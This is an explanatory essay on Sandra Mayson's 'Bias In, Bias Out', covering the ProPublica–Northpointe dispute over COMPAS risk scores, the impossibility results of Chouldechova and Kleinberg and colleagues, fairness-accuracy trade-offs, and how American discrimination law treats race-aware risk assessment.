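# Sandra Mayson on impossibility results and fairness trade-offs in risk assessment

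## The COMPAS dispute and Mayson's article

In criminal justice, a risk assessment is a statistical estimate of how likely a future event is, usually a person's new arrest. Parole boards in the United States have used such estimates since the 1930s, and during the 2010s their use spread quickly to bail and sentencing decisions. One widely used tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now Equivant. On 23 May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that called COMPAS biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that ProPublica's own data showed the tool was racially neutral. Sandra Mayson begins her 2019 Yale Law Journal article, *Bias In, Bias Out*, with this dispute and asks what racial equality could mean for such a tool.

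Mayson is a criminal law scholar and former public defender in New Orleans. She wrote the article as an assistant professor at the University of Georgia and joined the University of Pennsylvania's permanent law faculty in 2021, according to Penn Carey Law's *Infusion of Talent with Five New Faculty Members*. The American Law Institute lists her as Professor of Law there and an associate director of its Institute for Law & Philosophy. She also helped draft a model act on pretrial release and co-wrote court briefs against money bail, according to Inquest, a magazine to which she contributes.

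Mayson argues that the problem is prediction itself. Anyone who predicts has to assume that the future will resemble the past unless something intervenes. If Black people were arrested more often than white people in the past, a competent forecaster will predict that they will be again. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror. An algorithm reflects recorded data sharply and a judge reflects remembered cases less clearly, but both reflect the same unequal history. For judges, she says there is good reason to expect this. Replacing the algorithm with a judge therefore hides the inequality without removing it. Her argument covers only how tools classify people, not what courts then do with the classifications.

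### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release while a case is pending. They matched names and birth dates to court records up to April 2016 and looked for a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica merged medium and high into one group because, according to Northpointe's user guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies. The table below calls this merged group "high" and gives ProPublica's counts for Black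 and white defendants, along with the rates calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, labelled low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, labelled high | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, labelled low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, labelled high | 1,369 | 505 |
| All defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share labelled high | 58.8% | 34.8% |
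| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of high labels followed by a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

A group's base rate is the share of its members to whom the predicted event actually happens. Among Black defendants, it is 1,901 out of 3,696.

The false-positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged as high risk. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group, a rate that ProPublica gives as 44.85% and Mayson rounds to 44.9%. The false-negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had not flagged, which for Black defendants was 532 of 1,901. ProPublica based its charge of bias on these two rates. Black defendants with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as white defendants with no new arrest to have been flagged as high risk, while the opposite error was more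 common among white defendants.

The last row of the table instead covers only people flagged as high risk. Predictive parity holds when the same share of them has a new arrest in each group. COMPAS came close, at 63% and 59%.

In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica confused two measures that are easy to mix up. It wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of higher-risk Black defendants and 23% of higher-risk white ones, but those figures are the false-positive rates, the shares of defendants without a new arrest who had a high label. Among defendants with a high label, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the rate on that measure was slightly higher for white defendants.

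### The replies

Northpointe set out its defence in *COMPAS Risk Scales*, a July 2016 paper by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. The company argued that a high label meant about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. In a phrase that ProPublica quotes, it called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. Northpointe added that the error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. It had a real point, because a judge who has a score does not know whether the defendant will be arrested again, and needs to know what the score implies.

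ProPublica answered that defendants have a different perspective. A defendant who will not reoffend has an interest in how often the tool flags such people by mistake, and it did so far more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

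ProPublica also argued that COMPAS flagged too many Black defendants (59%, when 51% had a new arrest) and too few white defendants (35%, when 39% had a new arrest). This argument is weaker because it depends on the cutoff between low and high scores. If only scores of 8 and above count as high, the tool flags roughly 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants, well below each group's rate of new arrests. The gap in false-positive rates remains at this stricter cutoff, where ProPublica found rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

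Northpointe had also accused the reporters of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied this and cited a regression, a statistical model that compares otherwise similar people. After adjusting for prior crimes, later arrests, age and sex, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. This is suggestive, but COMPAS uses a long questionnaire and the regression included only a few facts, so the omitted answers could explain the remaining gap. ProPublica also claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own table, however, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. ProPublica had based the claim on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a label changes the odds of reoffending, and those odds started higher for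 Black defendants.

The most detailed outside criticism came in September 2016 from three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They objected that:

- Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or similar supervision, and ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial;
- ProPublica squeezed three risk categories into two, as if COMPAS made yes-or-no predictions;
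- a difference in average scores between groups does not show that a test is biased;
- the testing profession has standards for detecting bias, and ProPublica did not apply them;
- ProPublica read meaning into a result that missed the usual threshold of statistical significance, in a sample of over 10,000.

The first objection counts against Broward County at least as much as against ProPublica, because the county administered these scales to pretrial defendants.

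Flores and colleagues then ran the test they considered proper on 5,278 of the same defendants. They asked whether Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate, and found that they roughly were. Among people labelled low risk, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants were rearrested, compared with 56% and 53% of those labelled medium and 75% and 73% of those labelled high. The scores also ranked people about equally well in both groups. The chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who was not (the AUC) was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Adding race to the score did not improve the forecast by a statistically significant amount.

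This is good evidence for Northpointe's claim, but it does not refute ProPublica's finding. The researchers' own recalculation gives false-positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants, or 14% and 5% when only the top category counts as high risk. They were right that the size of the error rates depends on the cut-off, but the disparity appears at both cut-offs.

Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake that both camps had missed. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest, which left 998 too many people with a new arrest in the data. With those people removed, the base rates fall from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The share of high labels followed by a new arrest also falls, to 55% and 49%. The false-positive rates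 do not change, because they involve only people without a new arrest, and the false-negative rates barely change (27.9% and 48.8%). The correction therefore makes COMPAS look less reliable to a judge in absolute terms but leaves ProPublica's main finding intact. The gap in base rates, on which the rest of the argument depends, is still about 13 points.

### Why both sides were right

Mayson concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both correct but used different measures of equality. She attributes the gap in error rates to different base rates in the data and finds no sign that anyone skewed the algorithm. A group with a higher arrest rate will have higher average risk, so a tool that is equally accurate for both groups will flag more people in that group, including more by mistake.

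She shows this with two imaginary groups of ten people. Two people in the first group will be arrested again, and one in the second. An algorithm applies the same standard to both groups and flags four people in the first and two in the second. Half of its flags are correct in each group, so predictive parity holds exactly. But the false-positive rates differ, because it wrongly flags two of the eight people in the first group who will not be arrested again (25%) and one of the nine in the second (11%).

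Mayson (2016) had already used the example in slides dated 3 November 2016, also titled *Bias In, Bias Out*. The slides give the two groups the same figures (40% and 20% flagged, with false-positive rates of 25% and 11%) and list "Fairness v. Fairness" among the trade-offs. Only weeks earlier, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, had circulated proofs that such conflicts are unavoidable in general. The slides cite other computer science papers from that year but neither proof, while the 2019 article cites both. The slides are too brief to establish whether Mayson knew of the proofs at the time.

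Accepting that both sides calculated correctly does not settle which calculation should matter to a court, but it does shift attention to the base rates and why they differ.

### What an arrest record measures

The developers of COMPAS and most similar tools claim that the tools predict crime, but they can check the predictions only against arrests, which Mayson regards as a poor stand-in. Many crimes never reach the police, and police make no arrest for most of those that do. In FBI figures for 2017, arrests cleared 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences. Some arrests are also mistakes. The national arrest rate for Black people in 2017 was at least twice the rate for white people in every category of crime except drink-driving, liquor violations and drunkenness.

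Mayson separates two explanations for a gap of this sort. The first is distortion, in which people in both groups behave alike but police arrest one group more often for the same conduct. Her standard example is marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at about the same rate, though police have arrested Black users much more. She also cites federal investigations of the police in New Orleans, Ferguson and Baltimore, which found racial gaps in arrests that crime rates alone could not explain. The second explanation is a real difference in offending. Her examples are that white and Hispanic college students use illegal drugs more than Black and Asian students do, that white men commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime, and that rates of gun homicide have been higher in Black communities. She attributes such differences to who has been poor and segregated and who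 controls large sums of money, and insists that they are not evidence of anyone's innate tendency to commit crime.

No one can tell the two apart from arrest data alone. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups commit an offence, and that police catch 40% of the offenders in the first group and 20% in the second. The records would show 120 arrests per 1,000 people in the first group and 60 in the second. They would show the same if police caught 40% of offenders in both groups and the second group had only 150 offenders per 1,000. In either case, a tool that forecasts arrest perfectly would pass the test that Flores and colleagues applied, because that test compares scores with arrests. But in the first case, it would rate the first group as twice as risky as the second, even though both offend at the same rate.

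Mayson distinguishes distorted data from real differences in offending because the two problems call for different treatment. A different target variable, the recorded event that a tool is built to predict, can sometimes reduce distortion. Where distortion cannot be reduced, she thinks the data should not be used for risk assessment at all. A real difference in offending will show up in any accurate forecast, and adjusting the tool cannot remove it. She concedes that it will sometimes be impossible to tell which problem is present.

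Broward County may be such a place. In the sample Flores and colleagues studied, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Lowenkamp and the psychologist Jennifer Skeem have argued elsewhere that arrests for violence are largely free of racial skew in policing. If so, a gap like this one would reflect a difference in conduct. Mayson takes no position, saying she lacks the data and expertise to judge. The conflict between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's follows from the recorded rates, whatever produced them.

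## Why the measures cannot all be equal

In Mayson's two imaginary groups of ten people, half of the algorithm's flags are correct in each group, but the false-positive rates are 25% and 11%. The algorithm also flags everyone who will have a new arrest, so the false-negative rate is zero in both groups. Mayson then equalizes the false-positive rates, which makes another measure unequal.

To match the first group, the algorithm must wrongly flag 25% of the nine people in the second group who will not have a new arrest. That is 2.25 people, so groups of 40 with the same proportions are easier to picture. The second group then has 4 people with a new arrest and 36 without. The algorithm flags all 4 correctly and 9 of the 36 wrongly, so only 4 of its 13 flags (31%) are correct, compared with 50% in the first group.

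Mayson restores predictive parity by changing the flags in the first group, where 8 of the 40 people will have a new arrest. The algorithm now correctly flags only 4 of them and still wrongly flags 8 others, so 33% of its flags in that group are correct. But it misses half of the new arrests in the first group and none in the second. The table shows all three versions, with the first group's figure before the second's.

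| | Starting version | Equal false-positive rates | Predictive parity restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 40% / 20% | 40% / 32.5% | 30% / 32.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% / 50% | 50% / 31% | 33% / 31% |
| False-positive rate | 25% / 11% | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% |
| False-negative rate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 0% |

Mayson's tables list the share of the second group flagged in the last two versions as 30.3%, but the correct figure appears to be 32.5% (13 of 40). Predictive parity in the last version is only approximate. To make it exact, the algorithm would have to miss 56% of the first group's new arrests.

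### The proof for yes-or-no labels

No other set of repairs would have worked. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that holds for any tool that labels people as high or low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the group's base rate, and p/(1 − p) is the same quantity expressed as odds;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest;
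- FPR is the false-positive rate;
- FNR is the false-negative rate.

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two numbers gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false-positive rate.

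Under predictive parity, PPV is the same in both groups. If the false-negative rates are equal too, only the odds can differ between the groups, so different base rates produce different false-positive rates. The only exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong, which has a PPV of 1 and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it misses many new arrests. In Mayson's starting version, the second and third factors both equal 1, so the false-positive rates equal the odds, which are 0.2/0.8 (25%) in one group and 0.1/0.9 (11%) in the other.

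ProPublica's Broward counts fit the formula as well:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants, while the false-positive rate is 1.91 times as large. Most of the remaining difference comes from the last factor, because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were arrested again but only 52% of the white defendants who were. Mayson is therefore right that different base rates made some gap unavoidable for a tool with predictive parity. But the size of the gap also depends on where the tool's designers put the cutoff for each group.

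### The proof for probability scores

Many tools produce a score before anyone draws a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that state a probability, such as 0.3 for a 30% chance of a new arrest. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
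- **Balance for the negative class:** people without a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that all three can hold only if the two groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without a new arrest and y the average score of people with one. Calibration means that the scores of everyone in a group add up to the number of new arrests in it, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. That average also combines x and y in proportion to the numbers of people behind them:

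(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups. With Mayson's base rates of 20% and 10%, x must equal both 0.25 × (1 − y) and 0.11 × (1 − y), which is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everyone with a new arrest must then have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score can't tell people apart. Equal base rates also do not guarantee equal error rates. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) simulated two groups with the same average risk but more people at the high-risk end in one group. A single cutoff flagged more people in that group and gave it a higher false-positive rate.

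The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so the result also applies to human decision-makers, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. A judge who estimated each defendant's risk would face the same conflict, which supports Mayson's view that replacing the algorithm with a judge does not remove the inequality.

### How the two results differ

Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions concern average scores, while Chouldechova's error rates concern labels at a cutoff. This difference matters because, as Chouldechova notes, a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose everyone above the cutoff scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and the scores are calibrated. If half of the flagged people in one group score 0.9, 75% of that group's flagged people will have a new arrest. If only a tenth of the flagged people in the other group score 0.9, the figure is 63%.

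Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies to yes-or-no labels if each label's score is the share of people with that label who are arrested again. Calibration then requires this share to be the same in both groups for the low label as well as the high one. Chouldechova's version of predictive parity requires this only for the high label.

Mayson cites both papers, but her statement of the problem matches Chouldechova's result. She writes that when base rates differ, no tool can have predictive parity, equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates unless its predictions are perfect. This exception is slightly too narrow if predictive parity covers only the high label, because an imperfect tool could also meet all three conditions if its flags were never wrong. The exception is correct if the low label must also be equally reliable across groups. The difference matters little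 in practice because no real risk tool is always right about the people it flags.

### Is race neutrality unattainable?

Mayson concludes from this result that "Race neutrality is not attainable." That follows only if neutrality means equality on every measure at once. Richard Berk and colleagues call this standard "total fairness" in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017). It requires statistical parity, equal overall accuracy, equal error rates, equally reliable forecasts and the same ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. The proofs show that no imperfect tool can meet it when base rates differ. Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration, which makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages cannot match.

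Northpointe, however, meant only predictive parity when it called COMPAS racially neutral. The proofs allow that kind of neutrality, and Mayson herself writes that designers can achieve any one of the output measures. The proofs show that a tool equal on one measure will be unequal on another. Someone who thinks only the first measure matters can accept the mathematics and still call the tool neutral. Kleinberg and colleagues state their conclusion more carefully, writing that almost any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias".

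### How close a tool can come

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, which applies even if a court accepts measures that are only nearly equal. A tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. As the allowed deviation from the conditions shrinks to zero, so does the allowed deviation from equal base rates or perfect prediction. The theorem as stated does not quantify "nearly", but Chouldechova's formula can be used to do so for Broward County.

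For Black and white defendants combined, COMPAS wrongly flagged 35% of people without a new arrest and missed 35% of people with one. If those error rates had applied to each group, 66% of flags would have been correct for Black defendants and 55% for white defendants. Equalizing the two error rates, which each differed by about 20 points between the groups, would therefore have widened the gap in the share of correct flags from 4 points to about 12. The measures do conflict, but a court that cared about all three could choose a compromise between them.

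Some tools are much further from equality than the base rates require. Mayson describes an analysis by Berk and colleagues of people facing arraignment, in which the base rate of new domestic-violence arrests was 11% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants. The low-risk forecasts were designed to be equally reliable for both groups, but the false-positive rates were 24% for Black defendants and 2% for white defendants, and the false-negative rates were 49% and 93%. If the high-risk forecasts had been equally reliable and the false-negative rates equal, the difference in base rates would have made the false-positive rate about twice as high for Black defendants, rather than about twelve times as high. The rest of the gap came from how the tool divided its errors, which a designer can change.

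Equalizing one measure across groups can also widen the gaps in others. In a 2019 study of juvenile justice data, Berk trained one model for overall accuracy and another to have the same ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. According to Mayson, the second model flagged fewer people in both groups, but the racial gap in the share flagged grew from 16 to 19 percentage points, and the gap in false-positive rates grew from 12 to 14.

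### What equality costs in accuracy

Equalizing one measure can also make a tool less accurate overall. Mayson's main evidence comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They built their own model, which did not use race, to estimate the risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, and estimated the effects over 100 random splits of the data.

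The rule that prevented the most violent crime detained the riskiest 30%, whatever their race. Compared with that rule, the fairness requirements had these estimated costs:

| Requirement | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who were low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

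"Low risk" means that the safety-maximizing rule would have released the person. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person detained takes the place of someone riskier. Mayson pairs the 7% rise for equal false-positive rates with 17%, the figure for statistical parity, when the correct figure is 14%.

These are relative increases, and they depend on the decision to detain 30% of defendants. The model also treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally burdensome. The safety-maximizing rule also produced large racial disparities, detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

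Equalizing error rates does not necessarily help the group with the higher false-positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that it can often leave every group worse off. In one of their pretrial examples, the false-positive rates became equal when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance (AUC 0.57). Poor information pulls scores towards the group's average, so fewer people pass a high cutoff, but it also makes the tool worse at identifying who is dangerous.

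Mayson's other main example is less reliable. She reports that when Berk adjusted the juvenile data to produce statistical parity, the forecasts missed 92% of arrests for violence among white juveniles and 98% among Black juveniles. In a later note she gives false-negative rates of 40% and 50% for what appears to be the same adjustment. She cites different pages of Berk's article (186 and 189), so the figures may come from different forecasts, but she does not explain the discrepancy.

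The lower pair of false-negative rates is consistent with statistical parity. Combined with the false-positive rates and error ratios in the same note, it implies that the tool flagged about 11% of white juveniles and 10% of Black juveniles, and that the base rates were about 4% and 13%. The tool would then have missed roughly 16 arrests per 1,000 white juveniles and 64 per 1,000 Black juveniles. Because most violent crime is between people of the same race, the lower figures still support Mayson's concern that missed violence would fall more heavily on Black communities, though they do not support her description of the false-negative rates as "astronomical."

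### Is there a general conflict between fairness and accuracy?

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and names Mayson among the scholars who claim there is one. Their disagreement is narrower than this suggests, because Mayson writes that equalizing error rates might increase the total burden on Black communities, depending on the base rates and error rates involved, and Cofone accepts that the various definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

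He argues that designers can usually find many models that are about equally accurate but distribute their errors differently. A designer may therefore be able to reduce a disparity with little loss of accuracy, particularly when a tool is as lopsided as the one in the arraignment study. But it does not follow that an equally accurate model exists for every fairness requirement, and Chouldechova's formula applies to whichever model the designer picks.

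His more important argument is about what accuracy measures. Risk tools predict arrest, but courts care about crime. If arrest records exaggerate the difference between groups, a model that becomes less accurate about arrests could become more accurate about crime.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tested fairness requirements on the COMPAS data. They trained a model to reproduce COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk labels, then adjusted it until it flagged nearly equal shares of Black and non-Black people. Its accuracy in reproducing the labels fell by 31% for Black people and 5% for non-Black people. They also compared the predictions with records of reoffending over two years. False negatives fell from 90 to 3, while false positives rose from 231 to 421. They report equivalent results when they required equal error rates instead.

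Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that fairness need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. Their counts only weakly support this, because total errors rose by about a third, from 321 to 424. They also seem to confuse the two kinds of error in places, when they take the fall in false negatives to mean that low-risk people will rarely get a high-risk label, though this doesn't affect the total. Since one kind of error almost disappeared, the adjusted model may have achieved parity largely by giving nearly everyone the same label.

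The argument about arrests does not depend on this experiment. Flagging equal shares of each group could bring the labels closer to actual offending if a gap in arrests comes from uneven policing, but could move them further away if the gap comes from a real difference in offending. We cannot tell from arrest records alone which is true, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. They are right that predicting arrests less accurately need not harm public safety, but the COMPAS data cannot show that it does no harm. The objection is also weaker against Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates, which use arrests for violent crime because uneven policing probably distorts those arrests less than arrests for minor offences.

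## Mayson's classification of equality measures and discrimination law

When base rates differ, a tool cannot be equal on every measure, so someone has to choose among them. Mayson uses a distinction from American discrimination law to sort the measures that statisticians and computer scientists have proposed. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of race, while disparate impact means that a practice has unequal effects on racial groups, whatever its author intended. She groups input measures, which concern how a tool arrives at each person's score, under disparate treatment, and output measures, which compare results across groups, under disparate impact. She is sorting ideas of equality, and says that the scheme is not an analysis of who would be liable in court.

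### Input measures

Mayson lists two input measures. Colorblindness bars a tool from using race as an input or intentionally using a proxy for race. The single-threshold rule requires a tool to give two people with the same estimated risk the same score or label, whatever their race. If a tool gives a high-risk label to a white defendant with an 8% chance of a new arrest for violence, it must give the same label to a Black defendant with an 8% chance.

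Colorblindness governs how the tool estimates risk, while the single-threshold rule governs how the estimate is used. Both rest on the old principle that similar people deserve similar treatment. Colorblindness counts two people as similar if the tool estimates the same risk for them without using race, whereas the single-threshold rule counts them as similar if they have the same risk on the most precise estimate available, even if that estimate uses race.

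### Output measures

To illustrate the output measures, Mayson uses two more imaginary groups of ten. The algorithm again flags four people in the first group and two in the second, but it now misses one new arrest in each. The base rates are therefore three in ten and two in ten, compared with two in ten and one in ten in her earlier example.

| Measure | What must be equal | First group | Second group |
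|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share flagged | 40% | 20% |
| Predictive parity, high label | Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 50% | 50% |
| Predictive parity, low label | Share of unflagged people with no new arrest | 83% | 88% |
| Equal false-positive rates | Share flagged among people with no new arrest | 29% | 12.5% |
| Equal false-negative rates | Share missed among people with a new arrest | 33% | 50% |
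| Equal overall accuracy | Share classified correctly | 70% | 80% |
| Equal ratio of errors | False positives to false negatives | 2:1 | 1:1 |
| Equal AUC | Chance of ranking a pair correctly | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mayson gives no AUC values. Those in the table are calculated from her counts, with a tie counted as half a correct ranking. She defines the AUC loosely, as the chance that a tool will correctly order any two randomly chosen people by risk. The measure actually covers only pairs in which one person has a new arrest and the other does not. Records show only who was arrested, so nobody can check the order of two people with the same outcome. In the first group, 24 of the 45 possible pairs have the same outcome.

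Equal AUCs do little to prove race neutrality, though Mayson notes that developers often cite them as proof. In her example, the two groups' AUCs are almost identical, but one group's false-positive rate is more than twice the other's.

Some of the other measures depend on a prior choice. For statistical parity, someone has to decide whether to compare all defendants, all county residents or only defendants with similar records. The ratio of errors depends on which mistake is worse. For a Philadelphia pilot project, officials and others involved decided that missing a new domestic-violence arrest was ten times worse than wrongly predicting one, and Berk's team built the tool to accept ten false positives for each false negative it avoided.

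### What the law does with each family

Anyone bringing a claim under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause must prove disparate treatment. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the clause merely because it affects one race more than another. A defendant who could show only that COMPAS flagged Black people more often would therefore lose such a claim.

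Some statutes also allow claims based on disparate impact. The best-known is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion, a claim that reaches judgment has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
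2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Statistical parity is closest to the first step. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

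Title VII does not govern bail or sentencing, but the four-fifths calculation can be applied there by treating "not flagged" as "selected". In ProPublica's data, COMPAS left 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants unflagged. The first figure is 63% of the second, well short of four-fifths. If only scores of 8 and above are flagged, the figures are about 73% and 89%, and the ratio rises to 82%, which passes. The same scores can therefore pass or fail depending on the cutoff.

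Failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself make an employer liable either, because the employer can still justify the practice. For this reason, Mayson says that none of her output measures corresponds to liability under disparate impact law. She also agrees with the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who wrote in 2019 that constitutional law "provides no creditable guidance" on racial equity in risk assessment. A ban on intentional discrimination gives a court no reason to prefer equal false-positive rates to predictive parity when the designer had no racial purpose. Under disparate impact law, courts compare selection rates and then consider the justification, so that law does not rank the error measures either.

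### Three arrests in New Orleans

Mayson's two input measures can conflict. She gives an example from her time as a public defender in New Orleans. She writes that police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, so three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city. They hardly ever arrested white men, so the same record suggested that a white man was unusually risky. A tool that cannot use race treats the two records as identical, which overstates the Black man's risk and understates the white man's.

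Some invented numbers show the conflict. Suppose that 20% of Black men and 40% of white men with three past arrests will later be arrested for a serious crime, and that the two groups are the same size. A colorblind tool estimates the risk at 30% for all of them, so with a cutoff of 25% it flags everyone. A tool that uses race estimates 20% and 40%, so with the same cutoff it flags only the white men. Colorblindness forbids the tool that uses race, while the single-threshold rule forbids the colorblind tool because it flags Black men whose risk, on the best estimate, is below the cutoff.

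The example depends on what the tool predicts. If it predicts any arrest, and police keep arresting Black men for trivial things, three past arrests could predict a fourth well. Using race might then raise Black men's scores. Mayson's evidence fits a narrower target. She reports that Berk and the tool developer Marie VanNostrand, using different data, each found past misdemeanor convictions less predictive of future serious arrests for people of color than for white people. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found such large racial differences in what past arrests predicted that it switched to past convictions, even though this made its model less accurate.

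The COMPAS scores in Broward County do not show the New Orleans pattern. Flores and colleagues found that Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than white defendants with the same label, so adding race would, if anything, have raised Black defendants' estimated risk. Whether colorblindness hurts Black defendants therefore needs to be tested for each tool and target variable.

### Equal error rates and different cutoffs

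Mayson points out that equalizing false-positive rates will probably require different cutoffs by race. With ProPublica's cutoff of 5, COMPAS had a false-positive rate of 23.5% for white defendants. To match that rate for Black defendants, Broward County would need a separate cutoff for them, somewhere between 5 and 8. It would then flag a white defendant with a score of 5 but not a Black defendant with the same score.

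This breaks the single-threshold rule and is itself disparate treatment, so correcting an unequal output makes the input unequal. Mayson's 2016 slides already listed "disparate treatment v. disparate impact" among the trade-offs. Equalizing other output measures can cause the same problem. In his juvenile justice study, Berk trained separate forecasts for white and Black juveniles to equalize the ratio of errors. VanNostrand avoids this by keeping only the risk factors that predict equally well for both races, but Mayson warns that this could make a tool much less accurate.

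The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better and the city feared a disparate impact claim if it kept the results. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because a racial gap in results alone did not give the city a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a claim. Congress had outright banned different cutoff scores by race for employment tests in 1991. No equally specific statute covers risk assessment, where the Equal Protection Clause is the main obstacle.

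### Is race-aware design lawful?

Legal scholars disagree about how far that obstacle extends. Sonja Starr argued in 2014 that the Constitution bars sentencing tools from using even variables that correlate with race, gender or income. She also saw a general consensus that using race itself would be unconstitutional. Mayson calls the exclusion of race "an almost-universal orthodoxy".

Others think the orthodoxy goes too far. Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that simply banning data about race or sex from hiring algorithms could be useless or even counterproductive, because other variables can stand in for the missing ones. Mayson cites this in support of race-aware prediction, though it is a stronger argument about policy than about what courts will allow. Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law is less of a barrier to using race in algorithms than many people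 assume.

*Stretching Human Laws*, a Florida State University Law Review article, defends a middle position called "disparate learning processes", in which designers use race while training a model but withhold it when the model scores people. The article compares this to auditing procedures that the law already accepts, and argues that it can reduce bias while complying with Title VII. The method avoids different cutoffs by race, but it would not help the Black man in New Orleans much, because his score could not depend on what three arrests mean for someone of his race.

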